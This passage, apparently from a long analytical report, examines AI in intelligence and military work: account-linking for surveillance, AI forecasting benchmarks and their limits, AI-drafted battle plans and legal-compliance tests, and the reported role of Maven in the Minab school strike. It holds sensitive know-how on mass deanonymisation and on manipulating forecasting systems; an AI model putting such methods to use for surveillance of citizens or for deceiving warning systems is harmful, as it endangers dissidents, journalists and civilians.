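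A model could repeat such an audit every week, although that is still a proposal. Another proposal, from Shi and colleagues, is a tool that alters revealing details in a picture before its owner posts it. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of the original photographs within a kilometre of their true location, but only 4% of the altered ones. A military press office would mislead the public if it released altered pictures, so it might do better to use the tool to identify the riskiest pictures and withhold them.

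Public evidence for the other protective uses is much thinner, and they too are best treated as proposals. Counterintelligence officers could look for fake recruiters by linking profiles that one person seems to run. Sanctions investigators could search company registers and shipping records for firms that share a director, address or telephone number with a blacklisted company. Export-control officials could trace advanced chips through resellers in much the same way. A model suits these jobs because an investigator can check each link against the original record.

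Insider-threat detection looks for employees who may be spying or leaking. A model could compare the files each employee opens, copies and prints with what their job requires. But most odd behaviour has an innocent explanation, and there are few confirmed spies to learn from.

Palmieri and colleagues point out that an agency using a commercial cloud model may reveal whom it is investigating, because its questions pass through the provider's computers. They also found that researchers had tested agents for open-source intelligence only under benign conditions, whereas a sanctions evader has a strong motive to plant false records.

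### Screening for rare threats

Suppose an agency screens one million people, ten of whom are real threats. Its system has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of the threats, and 99% specificity, so it clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | about 10 | about 0 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The probability that a flagged person is a threat is then:

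9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

About 999 of every 1,000 flagged people are innocent. Clearing all the innocent people would take one investigator about 45 years at a rate of one per day. Specificity would have to reach 99.999% for even half the flags to be right.

A second check of the same quality would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch nearly all the threats, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They often won't be. For example, an innocent employee who works odd hours and has relatives abroad may look suspicious to both checks.

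Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about rare matches. They report that even if only one in 10,000 anonymous profiles has a match in the pool, their method can find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the method must wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the profiles that have no true match. Their test included about 5,000 such profiles, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

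Screening can still be worthwhile if a flag leads only to an easy, harmless check, such as a second look at a shipping document, but it is much harder to justify if a flag can lead to someone losing a job or being arrested.

### Surveillance at home

Security services used to have enough staff to follow only a limited number of people, which protected most people from their own government. At $1 to $4 a profile, trying to identify a million anonymous writers would cost $1 million to $4 million. The question-answering system that Kruus and colleagues expect for foreign intelligence could also be used on a country's own citizens.

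American agencies can buy much of the necessary data. According to the Spokesman-Review, a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies regarded commercially purchased data as publicly available, which in their view meant they could acquire and analyse it without a search warrant. The report also warned that the data can reveal intimate information about people's private behaviour and social connections. EPIC, a privacy group, considers such purchases a way around the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which banned domestic bulk collection.

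The issue drew wide attention in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI (quoted in Axios, *AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026).

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and lawyers disagree about whether analysing purchased data counts as a search. Those who think it doesn't argue that any company can buy the same records, and that a detective may compile a file from public sources without a warrant. Those who think it does argue that the finished file reveals things that no single record did. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history, even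 though the phone company already has it. But the police in that case had used a court order to get a suspect's records, whereas buying data on a whole city involves no court order or suspect.

Cornell law professor Michael Dorf argues in an essay on Justia that mass surveillance may already be unlawful. The law firm Jones Walker, in an analysis on Mondaq, treats the question as open because existing rules rest on the assumption that combining records would be slow and expensive.

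The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that no further restriction was necessary because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought it unlikely, given the legal limits, that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance. Agencies also have a practical case, because foreign services can buy the same data, so a ban would bind only the defenders, and because there may be no grounds for a warrant until someone has connected the records that point to a plot.

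Those are serious arguments, but Just Security objects that the official assurances rest on a definition of mass surveillance that excludes purchased data. An agency could use such data to compile a file on every resident without breaking its word. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes barring the government from buying data in bulk from brokers and requiring agencies to get approval, such as a subpoena or warrant, before using the technology.

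Rules like these help only where courts can enforce them. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use account-linking against dissidents, journalists and activists. A security service that has to justify its cases to a judge has good reason to avoid 10,000 false alarms, but a government that wants to silence its critics may not mind them. People will post less if they think any anonymous comment could lead to a visit from the police.

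## Forecasting events and warning of crises

A forecast gives a probability that something will happen by a stated date, so anyone can check it later. Few other intelligence products are as easy to test. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found that they did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who forecast much better, whom he called superforecasters. Researchers now measure AI forecasters against them.

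### How a forecasting system works

Suppose a foreign ministry asks whether a neighbour that has massed troops will invade before 1 March. A language model could answer immediately from its training data, but that data would not include this week's news. Purpose-built forecasting systems therefore work in stages. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in detail the system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The company Cassi AI uses a similar design.

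The system first splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the neighbour has moved field hospitals forward and what its leader has demanded. Cassi's software turns these into search queries and discards old or irrelevant articles. In Bridgewater's system, an agent chooses each new search based on the results of the last one.

The system also needs a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. If three of twenty comparable build-ups ended in invasion, 15% is a sensible starting point. The forecasting platform Metaculus prompts its own bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. It also tells them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

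Running a forecasting agent once isn't enough, because it may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues ran several agents separately and found that a plain average of their forecasts was hard to improve on. When another model read all the forecasts and chose a final number, accuracy fell because that model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervising agent that identified where the others disagreed and searched for facts that could resolve the disagreements worked better.

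The last stage is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by answering 60% when the true probability is about 85%. A statistical correction called Platt scaling pushes such answers away from the middle. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a power that developers choose by checking past forecasts:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

With a = 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69%, and a forecast of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) becomes 0.3%. A correction that improves accuracy on ordinary questions could therefore erase a faint early warning.

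### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers a real example. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with prices on the betting market Polymarket the day before the American elections in November. The Democrat won both of these races:

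| Democrat to win | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52%, so (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230 | 43%, so (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85%, so (0.85 − 1)² = 0.023 | 74%, so (0.74 − 1)² = 0.068 |
| Average | 0.126 | 0.196 |

Over 16 races the gap was smaller, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming the Democrat won an Alaska race that was still too close to call. Sixteen races on one night are also a small sample, because a national swing moves many of them together.

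If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster answers f, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when f equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices or ACLED's records of political violence. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

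In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary table.

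ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Harford reported in October that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, while ordinary people scored 62.8 and untuned language models just above 61. Forecasts at the top of this range are useful but far from perfect. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

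The superforecasters' score is based on forecasts they made in July 2024, and AI models have been answering different questions since then. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and was still collecting their forecasts in mid-October.

### Objections to the claim of parity

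Good Judgment replied within days with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little in common with the questions governments ask. In an earlier Good Judgment piece, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster said that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

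A further objection is that AI forecasters may simply be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) followed this up in *The Copier Line* by analysing 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by submitting the price unchanged. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both appeared to beat the price, but neither result remained significant after correcting for the 527 tests.

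ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 on market questions when they were given the market price, but only 51.5 without it, close to the 50 that a forecaster who knew nothing would score. The market scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models would forecast questions that no market has priced, which would include most questions about secret military plans. Access to the price didn't make the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters unfair, because the superforecasters had it too. Half of the market questions were also nearly settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100.

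The Forecasting Research Institute had already disclosed most of these limits, and its July announcement called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The new human round should address the age of the baseline. Good Judgment also wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers choose. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but such a contest would be a better test for governments.

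### Live contests at Metaculus

Metaculus comes closer to it. In each of its contests, ten professional forecasters and a team made up of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. The professionals have three days and can discuss each question, while the bots get the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability that each team gave to what happened:

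score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

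A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus found no clear trend at that point. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that by spring 2026 the professionals' lead had shrunk enough that chance could explain it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported an even smaller gap for the summer (p = 0.935).

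When the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July, Metaculus had published results only for the four contests that the professionals won comfortably, and the most recent of these was a year old. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two tests therefore came from their different dates. Metaculus also had a chart showing professionals well ahead as late as May 2026, but as Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it covered general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude without specialised forecasting software. Cassi's system has such software.

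Different rules explain some of the remaining difference between the ForecastBench and Metaculus results. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of superforecasters who mostly worked alone two years ago, and it supplies a market price. Metaculus uses current professionals who can confer, so the human competition is stronger. Individual professionals also still have an edge over individual bots, and four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. Combining more bots doesn't necessarily help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

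In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as evidence in its own favour, but the two latest seasons have largely removed that support. On the same questions, a team of humans no longer has a measurable lead over a team of the best bots. However, the questions cover only a few months and range from Tesla's deliveries to petrol prices, so they are of little use to a ministry that wants to know whether an ally's government will survive the decade.

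### Why a good average says little about warning

Suppose an analyst has to forecast each month whether a government will fall to a coup, and the true chance is 1%. Always answering 1% gives an expected Brier score of:

0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099

Always answering 0 gives 0.0100. An analyst who never warns of anything is therefore only 0.0001 behind one whose probabilities are exactly right.

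Even the exact 1% is no use as a warning, because it doesn't pick out the dangerous months. A much better system might cover 1,000 country-months, ten of which bring a coup, and give 30% to 20 of those months, six of them with coups, and 0.4% to the rest. Most governments would welcome such a system, yet its Brier score would be 0.0082, only 0.0017 better than forecasting 1% for every month. Nobody would notice that improvement in a benchmark that mixes coups with share prices and football. The gap between the superforecasters and Polymarket on the Senate races was about nine times as large.

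Small errors in a forecast probability can lead a government to the wrong decision. If reinforcing a border costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units in an attack, it is worth doing whenever the probability of attack is above 2%. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 4% would wrongly favor leaving the border as it is, but the error adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score.

Metaculus's score penalizes complacency more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event with a 1% chance will score an average of 1.4 points per question less than one who gives 1%, a gap larger than the professionals' entire lead in spring 2026. But contests are short, and with 99 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who gave 0.1% wins.

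Agencies could test a warning system by counting how many past crises it would have caught, how early, and with how many false alarms. But a current model has probably read about those crises, and a search tool can return articles published after the supposed forecast date. Alur and colleagues had to build checks for such leaks. A fair test therefore has to use live forecasts, made over many countries and years.

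There is also some evidence that accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to important ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on those probabilities may inherit the bias.

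Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) concluded in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then, but some of the report's reasons still hold. Crises are rare, records of them are inconsistent, and one person's impulse can set them off, as when a fruit seller's self-immolation triggered the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw more promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk and to work out what could follow just after a shock, especially in regions that get little attention.

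The contests support that view to some extent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how an agent from the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. Few foreign ministries have enough staff to give every small country that much attention.

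### Deception and warnings that change the outcome

Forecasting an attack differs from forecasting petrol prices because a leader preparing an attack tries to mislead observers. The leader may call the build-up an exercise, or withdraw a few tanks in front of television cameras. The withdrawal is evidence of peace only if a leader planning to invade would be less likely to stage it than one who wasn't. A system that has learned to favour the status quo is especially easy to fool, because the deceiver only has to make each week look like the last.

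Forecasting software could also help the attacker. If it is sold publicly, a hostile state can use it to estimate how likely its attack looks, see which reports of its preparations raise the probability, and hide those preparations better. A state might also mislead a system that relies on betting markets by placing bets to move the price in a market with few traders. These attacks are hypothetical, but Alur and colleagues expect that wide use of AI forecasters may make later predictions harder in adversarial settings.

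A sound warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a system correctly puts the chance of invasion at 60%, and the threatened state reinforces its border, which lowers the chance to 20%. If no invasion comes, the warning gets a poor Brier score of 0.36, although it may have prevented a war. An agency that used such scores to promote analysts or buy software would penalize the sources of its most useful warnings.

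One remedy is to forecast both the chance of invasion if the state reinforces the border and the chance if it doesn't. But only one condition will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. The wording can also mislead, because states tend to reinforce borders that are already in danger. Invasions may therefore be more common after reinforcement even if reinforcement prevents some of them.

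Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the best superforecasters. To test forecasts of cause and effect, these experts are using the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

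A government that forecasts unrest at home can change the outcome more crudely, by arresting a protest's organisers the day before it is predicted to happen. Nobody can then tell whether the forecast would have been right. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

### Government trials and leaders who don't listen

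Governments have made little evidence public. Balakrishnan and colleagues point to Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and mention the contractor Rhombus Power. According to Fortune (2024), four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rhombus used generative AI to forecast an 80% chance of an invasion for part of the US government. That forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.04. But a firm that often predicts invasions will sometimes be right, so judging the system would require a list of all the other events to which it gave an 80% chance.

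American intelligence has tested human forecasting much more openly. Its research agency, IARPA, ran tournaments to measure how accurately crowds could answer geopolitical questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume that work. RAND, an American research institute, used forecasts from several thousand people in its policy analysis, but has since ended the programme and shut down the platform. If a programme of this kind were still running, agencies could readily have compared machines with people on the agencies' own questions.

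Accuracy alone may not persuade anyone to act. Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, and de Neufville attributes part of the problem to the forecasts themselves. A minister who hears "35%" doesn't learn why the risk is that high or what would lower it. An AI system can answer these questions in minutes and rerun the forecast for each option, which a panel of experts could do only slowly and at great expense.

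Harford thinks something would be lost by handing forecasting over to AI completely, because experts and decision-makers learn from thinking through possible futures together. Ministers who have argued over a forecast may also be more willing to act on it. In remarks published by Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland-security official, wanted predictive tools to take leaders "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next.

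## Planning military operations

Once a government decides to use force, military staff must turn the decision into orders. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide this planning into four stages: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in a wargame and choosing one. They propose software to support the whole process, but note that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature existing systems are.

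### From mission to orders

Suppose a brigade has to open a road to a besieged town by Friday without crossing a nearby border. A model can draft something at every step, and each draft needs a different check:

| Step | What a model can draft | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and constraints | Tasks, deadlines and limits taken from the higher headquarters' order | An officer compares the list with the order |
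| Enemy options | Several ways the enemy might respond | Intelligence staff compare them with recent reports |
| Courses of action | Three or four distinct plans | A solver tests routes, fuel and timing |
| Wargame | Enemy moves and the brigade's answers | A simulator calculates movement and losses |
| Comparison | A summary of each plan's gains and risks | Staff rerun the simulation with worse assumptions |
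| Orders | Separate instructions for each unit | Software checks that times and places agree |

A solver is a program that searches for a schedule within a set of numerical limits, or shows that none exists. A language model might write a plan in which 60 lorries cross a bridge in 90 minutes. If the bridge can take only one lorry every two minutes, the crossing takes about two hours, and everything that depends on it starts late. The solver catches this error only if someone has given it the bridge's real capacity.

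Simulators handle distances and weapon ranges better than confusion and fear. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, said in November that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. He hopes AI versions of individual commanders will help, Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*. Mistakes about the enemy are especially damaging because, as Park and colleagues point out, staff plan their own manoeuvres around what they expect the enemy to do.

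The commander approves the staff's reading of the mission, chooses the plan and signs the orders. Software can't take over the choice by calculating better, because the choice requires a value judgment. If one plan opens the road to a town on Wednesday with 40 expected casualties and another opens it on Friday with 10, someone has to decide whether reaching the townspeople two days sooner justifies 30 more expected casualties.

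### Planning depth

Planning depth is the number of decisions ahead for which a planner can judge the consequences reliably. Suppose Blue's brigade is at the western end of a bridge, and a hill on the far bank overlooks the road. Blue can hold the bridge or cross it and seize the hill. Red can then counterattack or blow up the bridge, and Blue makes the third move. Both staffs plan before anyone moves. These invented scores show how good each result is for Blue:

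| Blue's first move | Red's reply | Score after Red's reply | Score after Blue's best third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the hill | Counterattack | +2 | +2 |
| Seize the hill | Blow up the bridge | +3 | −4 |
| Hold the bridge | Counterattack | +1 | +1 |
| Hold the bridge | Blow up the bridge | +1 | +1 |

If Blue's staff stops after Red's reply, seizing the hill scores at least +2 and holding the bridge only +1, so Blue attacks. Red's staff looks one move further. With the bridge gone, Blue's brigade must either stay on the hill without supplies (−5) or fight its way to a distant crossing (−4). Red therefore puts explosives on the bridge in advance and lets Blue take the hill. To see the trap, Blue would have had to calculate:

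value of a first move = the lowest score Red can force, given Blue's best third move

For the hill this is −4, the lower of +2 and −4, and for the bridge it is +1. An experienced officer might avoid the trap without calculating three moves ahead, because a brigade that depends on a single bridge is a familiar danger. Good judgment about a position can partly make up for looking fewer moves ahead.

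A wargame won't reveal the trap if Blue's software, which looks two moves ahead, also plans Red's moves. Red will then counterattack, because a score of +2 looks worse for Blue than +3, and the attack on the hill will pass the test. The US Air Force could face this problem because it plans to use the same AI tools for American and enemy forces. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do". Planners could partly compensate by giving Red a different model, more computing power or a human player.

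The number of possible move sequences grows quickly as a planner looks further ahead. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese test of strategic reasoning based on computer wargames. A standard scenario in these games offers 300 to 500 possible actions at each decision. With 300 options, three moves produce 27 million sequences. A planner has to ignore nearly all of them and may therefore miss the enemy's best reply.

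Long plans also fail because small uncertainties accumulate. If a plan has 50 steps, each step has a 0.98 chance of going as intended, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan survives intact is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 98% chance, the whole plan has about a 36% chance of success. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. The true chance is higher if the staff has reserves and alternatives, since a late convoy need not ruin the operation, or if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, a staff will often do better to plan the next ten steps carefully and replan than to trust a detailed list of 50.

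### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software against its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one Air Force software team took part in each of the two most informative rounds.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match available weapons to targets | Build courses of action for problems across several services |
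| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans judged workable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% judged workable for the best tool |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as on par with people's. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, warning in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all the machine plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and took expertise to spot. Both accounts could be true, because people also make unworkable plans.

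Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them. Software therefore has to discard the bad plans before a person sees any, which makes the solver and the simulator at least as important as the model that drafts the plans.

DASH 3 produced the more striking result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The tasks ranged from planning long-range strikes to moving aircraft to new bases. The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for people's typical performance, so the comparison favors the software. The Air Force also judged the plans itself.

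The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, put the human planners under stress and gave everyone about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read it. In a war, somebody would have to redo that work for each new situation. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

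The organisers saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but they had people add the effects of weather by hand, so the experiment was a weak test of the kind of error that worried the general. The published accounts don't name the companies or say which tools were reasoning models. DASH is therefore good evidence that software can draft tactical plans much faster than people, but only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

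Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round in which crews faced ambiguous problems and the rules of engagement changed partway through. That is closer to real planning, but Henley gives no figures for speed or for the share of workable plans.

### Tests of strategy and legal limits

Yin and colleagues drew 1,208 questions from records of more than 400,000 games on a Chinese wargaming platform. The questions cover reading the battlefield, predicting an opponent's choices and forming a plan. In planning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60 out of 100, ahead of average human players (45) but behind experts (81) and elite players (92). Models did worse at understanding opponents. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 49, below even people without specialist training (78).

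The paper reports that models were 60–70% accurate on sequences of 50 to 100 steps and 35–40% accurate on complete campaigns of more than 150 steps. The planning scores warrant some caution because another language model graded the answers.

The researchers also had a model from the Chinese company Zhipu play 16 scenarios against simple demonstration programs. The model set objectives, and fixed rules turned them into moves. It won about 63% of its games as Red and 19% as Blue, or 41% overall. This difference suggests that the scenarios or the opposing programs affected the results at least as much as the model's strategy.

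A workable plan can still be illegal. International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, bans attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military-law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade each plan.

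| Model | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, open-weight | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, small enough for a laptop | 31% |

Even 92% is low for decisions about lethal force. If a plan must satisfy five independent legal constraints, a model that respects each with probability 0.92 will respect all five only about 66% of the time. The small models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without identifying the hospitals as legally protected. The larger models' violations more often came from misjudging proportionality.

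Refusal rates were a poor guide to legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8%, but Claude complied with the law more often when it answered. Asking models to reason explicitly barely changed tactical quality but raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they were more likely to write down a legal limit before choosing a target.

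Contradictory intelligence reduced performance more than missing intelligence did. Replacing 40% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality from 0.84 to 0.48, while removing the same share of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the others, which would make them easy to deceive.

Small differences between the best models' scores mean little here, because the three models used as judges were also among those being tested, and in a check on 27 scenarios they agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on average. WGSR-Bench used models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, and WARBENCH ran in January and February 2026. Neither covers newer systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their scores don't show the limits of today's models, but the kinds of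 error they revealed are still worth testing for.

### Maven in the Iran war

The largest public case of AI in military planning comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence on possible targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, helped analyse intelligence and prioritise targets.

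Some commanders were pleased with the technology. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes the head of Air Force special operations on a tool used in the war. But measuring how much the tool helped would require an estimate of how many aircraft would have been lost without it.

On the war's first morning, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, but a UN mission later counted 157. At least 120 of the dead were children.

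The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The Intercept (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed a targeting error based on long-outdated coordinates, in which American forces mistook the school for part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that early damage assessments also pointed to the United States within a week. President Trump had blamed Iran, and the Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration still hadn't directly accepted responsibility.

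AI's role is much less certain. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes what officials said about the Pentagon's inquiry into the US strike on an Iranian primary school. Satellite pictures from 2018 already showed colourful walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.

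EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. An AI model may have picked it out, or the software may only have passed on an old database entry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) draws on the same Bloomberg investigation, so these accounts don't independently confirm one another. Its headline also overstates AI's role, since the investigation lists AI alongside other causes such as poor intelligence and staff cuts.

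Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision. If so, that person was formally responsible, but may not have had reason or time to question the recommendation.

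The Pentagon could resolve some of this by publishing its findings. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials intended to wait until after the November elections to release them. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

### Faster plans and slower checks

Faster planning can leave more time for review. If a commander has 30 minutes to decide, human planners working at the speeds in DASH 3 would leave 11 minutes for checking, while the software would leave at least 29. Faster planning might also help an outnumbered force survive by letting it replan before the enemy's next attack.

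The time saved is no longer available for checking targets if commanders use it for more strikes. If one team needs an hour to check a target, 1,000 targets a day require about 42 teams working around the clock. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command instead cut its ten-person team for preventing civilian harm to one before the war, and later restored only a handful of posts. Having so few reviewers makes it harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

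Haste may not explain Minab, however. A naval base is a fixed target that planners had probably listed before the war, so someone could have checked the entry against a recent image months earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that American forces broke their legal duty to take all feasible precautions. If AI makes it easy to compare every listed target with new images and analysts' old notes, that check arguably becomes a feasible precaution too.

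Speed is easiest to justify for moving targets, such as a missile launcher that may fire and leave within minutes. A commander striking buildings usually loses little by limiting the number of strikes to what reviewers can properly check.

### Weaker states and armed groups

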